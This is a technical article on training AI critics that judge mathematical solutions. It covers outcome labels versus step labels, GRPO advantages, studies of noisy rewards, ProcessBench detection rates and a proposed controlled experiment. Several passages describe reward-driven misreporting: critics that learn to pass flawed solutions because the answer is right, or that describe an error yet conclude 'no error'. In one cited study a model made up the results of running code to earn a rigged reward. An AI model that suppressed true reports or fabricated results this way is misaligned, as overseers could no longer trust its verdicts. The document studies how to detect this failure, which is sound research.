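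Ren and colleagues describe all their rates as lower bounds because their judge found only 61% of the hacks that experts confirmed. This overlooks the clean solutions that the judge wrongly flagged. In a sample of 300 solutions, experts labelled 35.2% as hacks and the judge flagged 32.4%, which implies that it flagged about 17% of the clean ones. Correcting for both kinds of error would raise the highest reported rate from 44.1% to about 62%, but lower GPT-5.5's from 21.0% to about 10%. The lowest rate, 8.2%, would become negative, a sign that the judge's error rates in the sample do not apply unchanged to the reported results. The researchers had deliberately filled the sample with solutions that an earlier judge had flagged, and these may be harder to classify than most.

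A judge's error rates can also depend on which solver wrote the solution. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave GPT-5.4's olympiad proofs 95.2%, the same as the score after human review, but it gave Claude Opus 4.6's proofs 66.1% when the reviewed score was 47.0%. The solutions used to measure R and F should therefore come from the same solver and the same kinds of problem as those the judge will count.

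Giving the judge the answer key doesn't seem to help it catch flawed reasoning in solutions with right final answers. Yeadon and colleagues gave eight AI models the certified answer and warned them that a correct answer does not imply sound reasoning. The models then caught 30 percentage points more of the errors in solutions with wrong answers. On flawed solutions with right answers, recall fell by 8 points, with an interval from −20 to +3.

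Some judges are too insensitive to errors for any correction to work. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), three AI judges accepted between 90% and 98% of unaltered solutions, and inserting errors that left the final answer right barely changed those rates. For such a judge, R nearly equals F, so the formula divides by a number close to zero. If R were 12% and F were 8%, an error of one percentage point in q would move the estimated flaw rate by 25 points.

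## What the wrong labels do to the training signal

A given flaw rate does more harm to a critic when the critic reads few solutions with wrong answers, because only those solutions reward it for reporting an error. Reporting every error still earns a high total reward if wrong answers are common, even though the label sometimes penalises it. But if wrong answers are rare, the critic can earn more reward by passing solutions in which it has found a genuine error.

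### When it pays to flag

Suppose a critic has read a solution and must either flag it or pass it. Let p be the probability that the final answer is wrong, given everything the critic has found. Under the 0.7-or-0 rule that Yang and colleagues use, a flag earns 0.7p on average and a pass earns 0.7(1 − p), so the flag earns more only if p is above one half.

The two rewards need not be equal. If the critic earns a for passing a right-answer solution and b for flagging a wrong-answer one, a flag earns more when bp > a(1 − p), which means

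**p > a / (a + b)**

Yang and colleagues also trained critics with unequal rewards. A reward of 0.6 for a correct pass and 0.8 for a correct flag lowered the threshold for flagging to 43%. Their 7-billion-parameter critic then passed fewer solutions with right answers, but a larger share of the solutions it passed had right answers. Swapping the rewards raised the threshold to 57% and had the opposite effects.

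In this calculation, an error matters only as evidence that the answer is wrong, and some errors are weak evidence. Suppose the answer is wrong in 95% of solutions with a slip in the main calculation, but in only 20% of solutions that apply a theorem without checking its conditions. Flagging the slips earns 0.665 on average and passing them earns 0.035. For the unchecked conditions, flagging earns 0.14 and passing earns 0.56. A critic that can detect both errors would therefore earn the most by flagging the slips and ignoring the unchecked conditions. A critic that solves the problem itself has even less reason to flag a solution whose answer matches its own, because p is then close to zero whatever the steps contain.

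Researchers still train critics this way. In one experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), the critic's reward depended directly on whether its assessment matched the true correctness label of a solution by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### How often the label penalises a true flag

A perfect step checker would flag every solution with a genuine error and pass all the others. Each ProcessBench problem set has equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers. Zheng and colleagues removed the few wrong-answer solutions in which annotators found no error, so the checker would disagree with the outcome label only on flawed solutions with right answers.

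| Problem set | True flags on wrong answers | True flags on right answers | Agreement with outcome label | Share of true flags penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 98.3% | 3.4% |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 90.6% | 15.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 83.9% | 24.4% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 74.1% | 34.1% |

On MATH, for example, the perfect step checker makes 594 correct flags, but 94 of them are penalised because the solutions have right final answers. With a reward of 0.7 for each agreement with the outcome label, the checker would average 0.634 per solution. A critic that predicted the label perfectly would average 0.7 while missing all 94 of those flawed solutions. The difference is much larger on Omni-MATH, where the perfect step checker would average only 0.519.

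Those solutions came from 2024 models. More recently, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) had experts annotate solutions to college-level problems in mathematics, science and engineering for *PRIME*, and found that 17.0% reached the right answer through a flawed derivation. The comparable figure for OlympiadBench is 16.1% (161 of 1,000 solutions). The PRIME figure may be too high, because the benchmark keeps only solutions on which an AI judge gave inconsistent verdicts.

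On all four ProcessBench sets, most true flags still earn the reward. If a critic knew only that a solution contained a genuine error, it should flag it. But this depends on half the answers being wrong. Let s be the share of solutions with right answers and r the flaw rate. The share of true flags that the label penalises is then

**sr / (sr + 1 − s)**

Suppose the solver improves until 90% of its answers are right, but 18.8% of the solutions with right answers still have flawed reasoning, the rate found on MATH. Of every 1,000 solutions, 100 would have wrong answers and 169 would have right answers with flawed reasoning. If a critic correctly flags all 269, the label penalises it for 169 of them, or about 63%. When the critic finds an error, the answer is wrong only 37% of the time, so the critic would get more reward by passing the solution.

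A better solver can make the critic's training signal worse, because a larger share of its flawed solutions may have right answers. Once the share of right answers, s, exceeds 1/(1 + r), where r is the share of right-answer solutions with flawed reasoning, most flawed solutions have right answers, and the critic is penalized for flagging them. With the ProcessBench flaw rates, that threshold is 97% right answers on GSM8K, 84% on MATH, 76% on OlympiadBench and 66% on Omni-MATH.

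This calculation holds the flaw rate fixed, but a better solver may well have a lower one. Going from 50% to 90% right answers multiplies the odds that the label penalises a true flag by nine, so the flaw rate would have to fall ninefold, from 18.8% to about 2.1%, to keep the penalised share at 15.8%. In the one training run that Ding and colleagues followed, the flaw rate stayed near 30% while accuracy rose.

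Balancing the data also changes the share of true flags that the label penalises. Yang and colleagues' one-to-one pairing holds s at one half. For the strong solver above, this would cut the penalised share from 63% to 15.8%, if the flaw rate stayed the same. For a weak solver, balancing raises the share. Early in Yang and colleagues' training, only about 10% of solutions had right answers. At a flaw rate of 18.8%, balancing would then raise the penalised share from 2% to 15.8%.

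They balanced the data to stop an unsure critic from favouring whichever verdict is rewarded more often. Without balancing, their critic's agreement with the outcome labels fell from 78.6% to 74.9%. Balancing removes this general incentive but doesn't correct any wrong labels.

### One group of critiques

Suppose GRPO compares eight critiques of a solution with flawed reasoning but a right final answer. Two critiques correctly flag the error and receive a reward of 0, while the other six pass the solution and receive 0.7. The mean reward is 0.525 and the standard deviation is 0.303. Standard GRPO calculates each critique's advantage by subtracting the mean from its reward and dividing by the standard deviation. The advantage sets the direction and strength of the update for that critique.

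| Verdict | Critiques | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error (true flag) | 2 | 0 | (0 − 0.525) / 0.303 = −1.73 |
| No error (missed error) | 6 | 0.7 | (0.7 − 0.525) / 0.303 = +0.58 |

Training penalizes each correct flag three times as strongly as it rewards each miss. The penalty grows as flags become rarer, and a single flag among eight critiques would have an advantage of −2.65. Once all eight critiques pass the solution, the group produces no update, so the critic can't learn from it to flag that solution again.

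The advantage applies to every token in the critique, so penalizing a correct flag discourages the reasoning that exposed the error as well as the final verdict. *Stepwise Think-Critique* relies on applying the advantage to every token to improve the critiques of earlier steps.

If the label had been based on the reasoning, the two flags would each have received a reward of 0.7 and the six passes 0. The advantages would have been +1.73 for the flags and −0.58 for the passes, so the wrong label exactly reverses the update. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) shows that the same reversal occurs in any group where every reward flips between 0 and 1.

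Dividing by the standard deviation also affects the flagging threshold. If the reward for a correct pass were 0.6 instead of 0.7, the mean and standard deviation in this example would shrink in proportion and the advantages would stay the same. So when each group contains critiques of a single solution, standard GRPO pushes the critic towards a threshold of one half, whatever the values of a and b. The unequal rewards could still matter for Yang and colleagues because their groups mix solutions and critiques. Unequal rewards also matter in Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops the division, as Gupta and Joshi note.

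### How this differs from random flips

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of reward error. The probability of a random error depends only on whether the output is truly good or bad. A systematic error depends on other features of the prompt or output, so a model can learn to trigger or avoid it.

Suppose a developer flipped the outcome labels of randomly chosen solutions. Plesner and colleagues show that if each group's labels flip with probability f, its average advantages are (1 − 2f) times the clean ones. At a flip rate of 9.4%, the signal would keep 81% of its strength and still have the correct direction for every solution. With enough data, the flips would largely average out.

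In the balanced MATH set, the outcome label is also wrong about the reasoning in 9.4% of solutions, but all of these have right answers and flawed reasoning. The training signal pushes the critic toward the wrong verdict at full strength on these solutions and is correct on the rest. Collecting more data adds more examples of the same mistake. The label never marks a sound solution with a right answer as incorrect, so it can teach a critic to miss errors but doesn't reward false alarms.

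The same distinction limits what a general theory of noisy rewards can say about critics. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, summarise a checker's quality as J, the probability that it rewards a good output minus the probability that it rewards a bad one. They then model how the share of bad outputs, x, changes during GRPO training on a prompt:

dx/dt = −η (J/σ) x²(1 − x)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, bad outputs disappear over time and noise only slows the process. If J is negative, bad outputs replace the good ones.

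The equation describes one prompt at a time, and a critic's prompt is a particular solution. If that solution has flawed reasoning but a right final answer, the outcome label rewards every wrong verdict about the reasoning and no right one, so J is −1. Training on that solution alone would drive the critic to pass it every time. Computing J over the whole balanced MATH set obscures this problem by making the label look safe. J is about 0.81 there, because the label rewards 90.6% of right verdicts and 9.4% of wrong ones.

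A critic trains on many solutions at once, and what it learns from flagging errors in wrong-answer solutions may carry over to flawed solutions with right answers. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observed something similar in solvers in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* When half the answer keys were wrong, the model at first improved about equally on problems with right and wrong keys, but later it fell behind on those with wrong keys. If critics follow the same course, they would first get better at reporting errors of all kinds, then learn which kinds they aren't rewarded for reporting.

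### The dispute over noisy rewards

Researchers disagree about how much wrong rewards matter. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, reported that a model could tolerate a lot of noise, and Plesner and colleagues also found small losses at moderate noise rates. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rejected the idea that such training is robust to bad data. The models in the table below were all learning to solve problems or write code, not to critique.

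| Study | Solver and task | Noise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B, mathematics | Random flips of 40% of rewards | 72% accuracy, against 75% without noise |
| Rad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, Python | Random flips at various rates | Improved when J was positive, got worse when it was negative |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, Python | Random flips of whole groups | Within 1 point of clean training up to 20% noise, about 2 points lower at 30% |
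| Zhu and Kang | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | Wrong answer keys taken from the model's own mistakes | 1.5 points lower at 10% noise, 9.8 at 100% |
| Yang, Zhu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base, mathematics | Wrong keys that the model could or could not produce | At 10% noise, 38.2% accuracy with producible keys and 44.5% with the others; at 90%, 21.7% and 36.2% |
| Egashira and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, arithmetic | Random and systematic errors | Random errors delayed learning; systematic rewards for wrong answers caused plateaus or collapse |

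Much of the disagreement over how much wrong labels harm training comes from differences in the kind of noise studied. Zhu and Kang object that Lv and colleagues flipped rewards at random, whereas a real answer checker applies the same wrong key every time. They also found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong labels in an earlier dataset were right, which had made training on wrong labels look less harmful than it was. Gupta and Joshi, who surveyed 58 studies, conclude that how errors are structured matters more than how often they occur, and that the two sides had mostly tested different errors.

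Even the evidence for tolerating random noise is limited. According to Gupta and Joshi, a Llama model in the experiments by Lv and colleagues collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although J was still 0.4. Plesner and colleagues had only 90 validation problems, and at 20% noise their 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. They drew new random flips each time a problem came up. A critic's outcome label has a persistent blind spot instead, and they state that their controlled experiments do not model a checker with that kind of error.

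The experiments by Yang, Zhu and colleagues are closer to the critic's situation. If the answer key is wrong and the solver never produces that wrong answer, none of its attempts are rewarded and it learns nothing from the problem. If it sometimes produces that answer, training rewards the mistake. At 90% noise, keys of this second kind left the solver below its starting accuracy of 24.8%. But at 50% noise, the two kinds of key gave almost the same accuracy on mathematics, 35.5% and 36.1%. A critic, though, can match every wrong label, because "no error" is always one of its two possible verdicts.

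Egashira and colleagues altered an arithmetic checker so that it accepted any output containing a chosen word, even if the answer was wrong. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its solutions with it but still did mostly correct arithmetic, and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the word was "python", the model wrote code and made up the result of running it. Its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an unaltered checker. The outcome depended on how common the rewarded behaviour was at the start of training and whether it tended to accompany right answers.

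The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the training results. In another test, the checker accepted answers close to the right one. Accepting close answers on only one side of the right answer halved the range of wrong answers that earned a reward, but the results were worse.

Wrongly rejecting good outputs did less damage. When the checker rejected every answer written in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving. A critic penalised for a correct flag has no such workaround. It can give only two verdicts, so when the label marks the correct one as wrong, the critic can earn the reward only by passing the flawed solution.

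If the pattern from arithmetic holds for critics, they are more likely to plateau than collapse on problems like those in MATH. Training rewards them for passing right-answer solutions, which is the correct verdict there 81% of the time. They would keep catching errors that lead to wrong answers and miss the rest. The prospect is worse on Omni-MATH, where passing a right-answer solution is wrong slightly more often than it is right.

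PRIME is the closest test of the same labelling error, though again with a solver. Wang, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base with two kinds of reward. One required only a right final answer, and the other also required a verifier to accept the derivation. The stricter reward raised accuracy by 8.3 points on AIME 2024, 9.1 on AIME 2025 and 7.3 on BeyondAIME. Rewarding right answers with flawed derivations can therefore lower a solver's accuracy, even though these solutions are a minority.

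The small losses in some other studies may be due to abilities that Qwen models already had. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen. Results from a solver that can improve without useful rewards provide little evidence about a critic that has to learn from its labels which errors to report.

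A small average loss would also not show that a critic is reliable, because the damage is concentrated in solutions that reach the right answer with flawed reasoning. On the balanced MATH set, a critic could pass every one of these solutions and still agree with the expert annotators on 90.6% of cases.

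## Testing whether a trained critic passes flawed solutions

To test whether a critic has learned to pass flawed solutions, a developer needs to score it separately on three groups of solutions whose reasoning experts have labelled.

### Three rates

| Rate | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Detection rate, right-answer flawed solutions | Flagged solutions ÷ all solutions with a right answer and a genuine error |
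| Detection rate, wrong-answer solutions | Flagged solutions ÷ all solutions with a wrong answer |
| False alarm rate | Flagged solutions ÷ all sound solutions |

If outcome labels have damaged a critic, its detection rate should be lower on right-answer flawed solutions than on wrong-answer solutions of similar difficulty. If both detection rates fall during training, the critic may have become less likely to flag any solution. The false alarm rate is also needed, because a critic that flags every solution would have perfect detection rates on both groups. All three rates should be measured before and after training, because the critic may have been poor at finding these errors from the start.

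The test should give the critic the same information it will have in use, which usually means withholding the answer key. If the critic also names the step where the error occurs, the developer should report both how often it flags flawed solutions and how often it names the right step. Some critiques will describe the error but still conclude "no error" because the final answer is right. In these cases the critic has passed a flawed solution, but the developer should also count them separately because they show that the critic can still find the error and has only stopped reporting it in the verdict.

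Flawed solutions with right final answers are the hardest group to collect, and a small sample gives an imprecise estimate of the critic's detection rate. If the rate is near 50%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points with 50 such solutions and about 7 with 200.

### How one score hides the failure

Zheng and colleagues score critics on ProcessBench with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones. Some of the flawed solutions have wrong final answers and others have right ones, so a gain on one group of flawed solutions can hide a loss on the other.

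Suppose a developer tests a critic on the 1,000 MATH solutions in ProcessBench before and after training it on outcome labels. For simplicity, assume the critic correctly locates the error whenever it flags a flawed solution.

| | Solutions | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 500 | 400 (80%) | 475 (95%) |
| Right answer, flawed | 94 | 75 (80%) | 19 (20%) |
| Right answer, sound | 406 | 81 (20%) | 20 (5%) |
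| **F1 score** | | **80.0** | **88.7** |
| **Agreement with the answer key** | | **74.4%** | **93.6%** |

The critic now misses four in five flawed solutions with right final answers, up from one in five. Both summary scores still rose because the critic improved on the two larger groups.

A critic could outscore every model that Zheng and colleagues tested on ProcessBench in 2024 without catching a single flawed solution that has a right final answer. If it located every error in the wrong-answer solutions and passed everything else, its F1 scores would be 98.3 on GSM8K, 91.4 on MATH, 86.1 on OlympiadBench and 79.4 on Omni-MATH, for an average of 88.8. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o1-mini, averaged 87.9.

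### Detection rates for three reward models

The most direct evidence comes from process reward models. In January 2025 Zhang and colleagues tested several on the 521 right-answer flawed solutions in ProcessBench, counting a success only if the model identified the first wrong step. Three of the models are especially useful to compare, since all started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct:

- The "rollout-label" model learned from Math-Shepherd, a public dataset whose step labels come from rollout estimates, and so from final answers.
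- The "human-label" model learned from PRM800K, the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected.
- The "released" model is the team's own Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which learned from rollout labels that an AI judge had confirmed.

Over all 521 cases, the rollout-label model found 3.6% of the errors, the human-label model 33.4% and the released model 55.7%.

Those figures alone don't show that the rollout-label model is worse on solutions with right answers, because it might be poor at finding errors everywhere. Zhang and colleagues also report each model's accuracy on all flawed solutions, so the rate on those with wrong answers can be calculated by subtraction. On MATH, the rollout-label model located the error in 112 of 594 flawed solutions (18.9%). Nine of these were among the 94 solutions with right answers, and the other 103 were among the 500 with wrong answers, a rate of 20.6%.

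The table gives the same calculation for each model and problem set. "Right" and "wrong" refer to the final answers of the flawed solutions.

| Problem set | Rollout-label: right | Wrong | Human-label: right | Wrong | Released: right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (only 7 right) | 0% | 48% | 43% | 54% | 43% | 73% |
| MATH | 10% | 21% | 50% | 48% | 68% | 68% |
| OlympiadBench | 4% | 8% | 32% | 37% | 48% | 58% |
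| Omni-MATH | 1% | 5% | 28% | 31% | 56% | 55% |
| All, adjusted for difficulty | 4% | 10% | 33% | 36% | 56% | 58% |

The last row weights each set's wrong-answer rate by the number of right-answer flawed solutions in that set, because half of the right-answer flawed solutions come from Omni-MATH, the hardest set, compared with 29% of the wrong-answer flawed solutions. Without the weighting, the human-label model would appear to have a gap of 7 points, mostly because its right-answer cases were harder.

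The rollout-label model was less than half as likely to locate an error when the final answer was right. On MATH the gap is 11 points, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 18. The other two models did about equally well whether the final answer was right or wrong, except on the seven GSM8K cases and on OlympiadBench, where the released model had a 10-point gap. So errors in solutions with right answers don't seem to be inherently much harder to find. This pattern would be expected if labels based on final answers teach a model to overlook such errors.

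### What the comparison leaves open

These models were trained to classify labelled steps, so they are not critics trained by reinforcement learning. Their labels also differ from a critic's outcome label, because a rollout estimate can mark an early step wrong even when the solution ends with the right answer.

Besides label quality, the training sets differed in size (about 440,000 samples in Math-Shepherd and about 264,000 in PRM800K) and in the solutions they contained. The rollout-label model also flagged solutions much less readily, with a false alarm rate of about 5%, compared with 11% for the human-label model and 12% for the released one. If errors behind right answers tend to look less serious, a model that flags less readily would miss more of them whatever labels it was trained on. A fairer comparison would adjust each model's threshold until all had the same false alarm rate.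 For a critic that writes its verdict, a developer could sample several critiques of each solution and vary how many must flag an error before the solution counts as flawed.

Results from the original Math-Shepherd PRM, an older model, weaken the case against rollout labels. On MATH, it found 13% of the errors in solutions with right final answers and 19% of those in solutions with wrong ones. The two rates were closer on OlympiadBench (14% and 15%) and Omni-MATH (15% and 14%). But on those last two sets it also flagged more than a quarter of the sound solutions, so it may have found some errors by lucky guessing, which would happen about equally often in both groups.

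Requiring the exact step also makes all the detection rates look low. Ding and colleagues tested the released model on right-answer solutions from ProcessBench and counted a flag on any step as a detection. By that measure, it caught 83.5% of the flawed solutions, up from 55.7% when the exact step was required. The two teams appear to have scored the same solutions, because their results imply almost the same false alarm rate. The released model therefore often flagged flawed solutions at the wrong step. We can't tell from Zhang and colleagues' figures how often the rollout-label model did the same.

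### Drift towards scoring the final answer

Zhang and colleagues also found signs that some process reward models mainly judge the answer instead of the steps. They looked at where each model gave its lowest score in solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. For four public models, including the original Math-Shepherd PRM, the lowest score fell on the last step, which usually contains the final answer, in more than 40% of solutions. If the lowest score fell at random in a seven-step solution, it would be on the last step about 14% of the time. The proportion was much lower for the two models the team released.

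A low score on the last step is not always a fault, since a solution can go wrong there, and an earlier error can lower the scores of all the steps after it. But a second result supports the same conclusion. When Zhang and colleagues used models trained on rollout estimates to choose among solutions, ranking by the last step's score worked better than multiplying all the scores or taking the lowest. For models trained on labels from humans or an AI judge, it worked worse.

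The usual way of testing reward models encourages this drift. In a best-of-N test, a solver writes N solutions to each problem, the reward model scores them, and the test checks only whether the top-scoring solution has the right final answer. Suppose a solver makes eight attempts at a hard problem, and the only one with the right answer contains a flaw in its reasoning. A reward model that detects the flaw gives that attempt a low score, so it may pick a wrong-answer solution whose error it missed and fail the test. It would have passed if it had overlooked the flaw and favoured the attempt because its answer looked plausible.

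Developers who select models this way could therefore discard the model that checks reasoning better, or fail to notice how much better it is. When choosing among eight solutions, the rollout-label model averaged 64.3% and the human-label model 64.9%, although the human-label model found about nine times as many errors in solutions with right answers.

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*. Their reward model learns from a small set of human step labels and a larger set of outcome labels. When they removed the step labels, its best-of-N score barely changed, from 74.4% to 74.2%, but its ProcessBench score fell from 65.8 to 56.2. A version with only step labels scored 58.3 on ProcessBench, so the missing step labels may not explain the whole drop, and both kinds of label seem to have helped the model find errors.

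### Models that flag too much

Many models flag sound solutions as flawed before any critic training. Ding and colleagues built FlawedPositiveBench from the ProcessBench solutions with right final answers. They found that several models caught most flawed solutions but also flagged many sound ones, often over trivial matters such as unsimplified fractions.

The last column below is derived from the other two, assuming that the benchmark contains all 1,700 right-answer solutions.

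| Model | Flawed solutions flagged | Flags that were correct | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 66.2% | 50.0% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 97.9% | 69.4% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 91.0% | 74.3% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 83.5% | 76.6% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.8% | 85.1% | 7% |
| FAPO-GenRM-4B | 91.4% | 87.5% | 6% |

The share of flags that are correct depends on the share of solutions that are flawed, and about 31% are flawed in this benchmark. If only 5% were flawed, about 21% of Qwen3-4B-Instruct's flags would be correct at the same detection and false alarm rates. The false alarm rate transfers more easily between datasets.

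Outcome labels could still damage a critic that over-flags, and the over-flagging could make the damage harder to notice. If a model starts with many false alarms, learning to pass solutions with right answers can raise its overall accuracy even as it stops making true reports. Every flag in this benchmark is on a solution with a right answer, so an outcome label would penalise all of them. Qwen3-4B-Instruct would be penalised for more than two true reports for every false alarm. For the more accurate Qwen3-32B, the ratio is nearly six to one.

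The last model in the table shows that reinforcement learning can reduce false alarms while keeping most of the true flags. Ding and colleagues trained FAPO-GenRM-4B from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using labels for the reasoning instead of the answer key. The false alarm rate fell from 19% to 6%, while detection fell from 97.9% to 91.4%. Their prompt gave the critic the reference answer, so the results may differ for a critic without it.

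### Critics trained by reinforcement learning

Several studies have trained critics with rewards based on final answers, but the results below don't separate right-answer flawed solutions from the other groups.

Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) report the most encouraging result in *RefCritic*. They first fine-tuned two models on about 10,000 critiques, then rewarded them for verdicts that matched the answer key and, later in training, also for critiques that helped a solver correct its answer. Although the training used no step labels, one critic's average ProcessBench score rose from 49.7 to 68.0 and the other's from 68.8 to 77.1. Training on final answers can evidently improve how well a critic locates errors overall. However, the final scores are all below the ceilings calculated above for a critic that misses every error behind a right answer, so such a critic could still have earned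 them.

Tang and colleagues also found that critics often reached the correct verdict through flawed or superficial reasoning. After fine-tuning alone, one critic judged AIME 2025 solutions with 80.6% accuracy, compared with 51.8% for the untrained model. But when the solver revised its solutions using that critic's critiques, its accuracy reached only 15.0%, compared with 14.5% using the untrained model's critiques.

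*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* reports a similar weakness after reinforcement learning. Wu and Raghunathan (2026) had a solver revise its answers to hard mathematics problems over up to 20 rounds of feedback from a critic. Rewarding the critic only for accurate verdicts helped the solver marginally. They argue that training on final answers can make a critic better at recognising wrong solutions without teaching it to locate the mistake when the reasoning looks convincing. Their main measure is whether the solver reaches the right answer, so it too gives no credit for catching flawed reasoning behind a right answer.

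Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) come closer to the three-rate test in *Critique-RL*. They tracked a critic's accuracy separately on right-answer and wrong-answer solutions to GSM8K problems. When they rewarded the critic only for the solver's revised answers, it improved on one group and got worse on the other. A direct reward for agreeing with the answer key improved both. But the answer key also supplied the test labels, so a true report of flawed reasoning in a right-answer solution counted as a mistake. The training could have suppressed such reports, and measured accuracy would have risen as a result. GSM8K is also poorly suited to detecting this effect, because so few right-answer solutions to its problems are flawed.

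*DeepCritic* comes closest to a controlled comparison. Yang and colleagues trained the same starting critic on two sets of labels. Its average score across three error-finding benchmarks started at 54.1. Reinforcement learning raised it to 63.5 with 14,200 rollout-labeled solutions, and to 67.1 with 40,700 solutions that had human step labels. In the rollout data, the researchers marked a right-answer solution as error-free if more than half of the completions from every intermediate step reached the right answer. They probably dropped the other right-answer solutions, and if so, the critic trained on this data was never rewarded for flagging a right-answer solution.

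Training on human labels gave better results on every ProcessBench set, but it isn't clear that flawed solutions with right answers were the reason. If they were the main cause, the gap should be widest on Omni-MATH, where they make up a third of all flawed solutions. The gap was 3.7 points there and 7.0 on MATH, the source of the problems in the human-labelled data. Familiar problems and almost three times as much training data may explain much of the difference.

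### An experiment that would isolate the effect

To find out what the wrong labels do, a developer should train copies of one critic on the same solutions and change only the disputed labels. Suppose the training set has 2,000 solutions with right answers and 2,000 with wrong ones. Experts need to check only the right-answer half, because almost every wrong-answer solution contains an error. If they find flaws in 20% of the right-answer solutions, 400 labels are in dispute. The developer could then train four versions:

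| Version | Treatment of the 400 flawed solutions | Other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome labels | Labelled "correct" | Unchanged |
| Expert labels | Labelled "incorrect" | Unchanged |
| Omitted | Replaced with more sound solutions | Unchanged |
| Random errors | Labelled "incorrect" before the flips | 400 labels flipped at random across the whole set |

Comparing the critic trained on outcome labels with the one trained on expert labels would measure the total effect of the disputed labels. If the critic trained without the flawed solutions did as badly as the one trained on outcome labels, the harm would come from a lack of useful examples rather than from the penalties. The version with random errors would test whether 400 mistakes do more harm when they all fall on the same kind of solution.

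The developer should measure the three rates at regular intervals, since detection may improve early in training and decline later. Repeating the experiment with 90% right answers in the training data should make any damage easier to see. At a 20% flaw rate, the outcome label would then penalise 64% of a perfect step checker's true flags, compared with 17% in the balanced set.

The 521 right-answer flawed solutions in ProcessBench are enough to detect a fall in the detection rate from 50% to about 40%. The 94 from MATH are enough to reliably detect only a larger fall, to about 30%. Each version should also be trained several times with different random seeds, because two runs on identical labels can produce critics with different detection rates.

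## Correcting labels with step annotations

The most direct fix is to base labels on the reasoning instead of the answer key. A first-error label gives the number of the first faulty step, or "none" if the solution is sound, and the critic is rewarded for matching it.

In the |x| example, the outcome label was "correct", so critique A got nothing for reporting the subtraction error. The first-error label for the same solution is "step 1". If a critique earns 1 for matching this label and 0 otherwise, the rewards change as follows.

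| Verdict on the solution | Outcome label | First-error label |
|---|---|---|
| Error in step 1 | 0 | **1** |
| Error in step 2 | 0 | 0 |
| No error | 1 | 0 |

The middle row is a remaining weakness, because a critic that notices the flaw but blames the wrong step still earns nothing. Suppose a critic thinks a solution contains an error with probability e, and would name the right step with probability k if there is one. A flag earns ek on average and a pass earns 1 − e, so flagging pays only if

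**e > 1 / (1 + k)**

A critic that names the right step two times in three has to be more than 60% sure of an error before flagging has a higher expected reward than not flagging. If it can only guess among ten steps, it has to be about 91% sure. Exact matching therefore makes a critic less likely to flag errors that are hard to locate. Outcome labels cause a worse problem, because they penalize a critic for flagging an error in a solution with a right final answer even when it is certain of the error.

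### Labels from people

PRM800K, the human-labelled dataset that Lightman and colleagues released in 2023, contains few solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, because labellers mostly received solutions with wrong answers. In a short first phase, which produced about 5% of the labels, labellers judged several possible continuations at every step, which was slow and repetitive. In the second phase, a model wrote many solutions to each problem, and labellers received the wrong-answer solutions that the current reward model ranked highest, because it had evidently missed a mistake in each one. Labellers stopped at the first bad step. This phase had ten rounds, and the researchers retrained the reward model between them.

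To qualify for the second phase, labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. The researchers then hid 10 to 20 more test problems in each round and removed labellers whose work quality dropped too far. Labellers saw the right final answer but no reference solution. Knowing the answer helped them notice their own misunderstandings, but it may also have made them more lenient towards a solution that reached it.

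Lightman and colleagues describe 14.2% of the solutions as ending correctly but do not count how many of those contain a flaw. If that percentage refers to final answers and holds for the 75,000 solutions used in training, about 10,700 had right answers. About 2,000 of those would be flawed at the 18.8% rate that ProcessBench found on MATH. They would make up about 3% of all the flawed solutions in PRM800K, compared with 16% in the balanced MATH set. The true number may be lower because the researchers added some correct solutions on purpose.

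Even so, the PRM800K-trained reward model from the previous section located errors almost as often in solutions with right answers as in those with wrong ones. A model can apparently learn to find errors mainly from wrong-answer solutions, as long as its labels don't also train it to overlook errors in right-answer solutions.

### Labels from a stronger model

A language model can label steps far more cheaply than people can. *ScalePRM* (2025) has a model check each step several times independently and combines the judgements into one label, so it needs neither human annotators nor an answer key.

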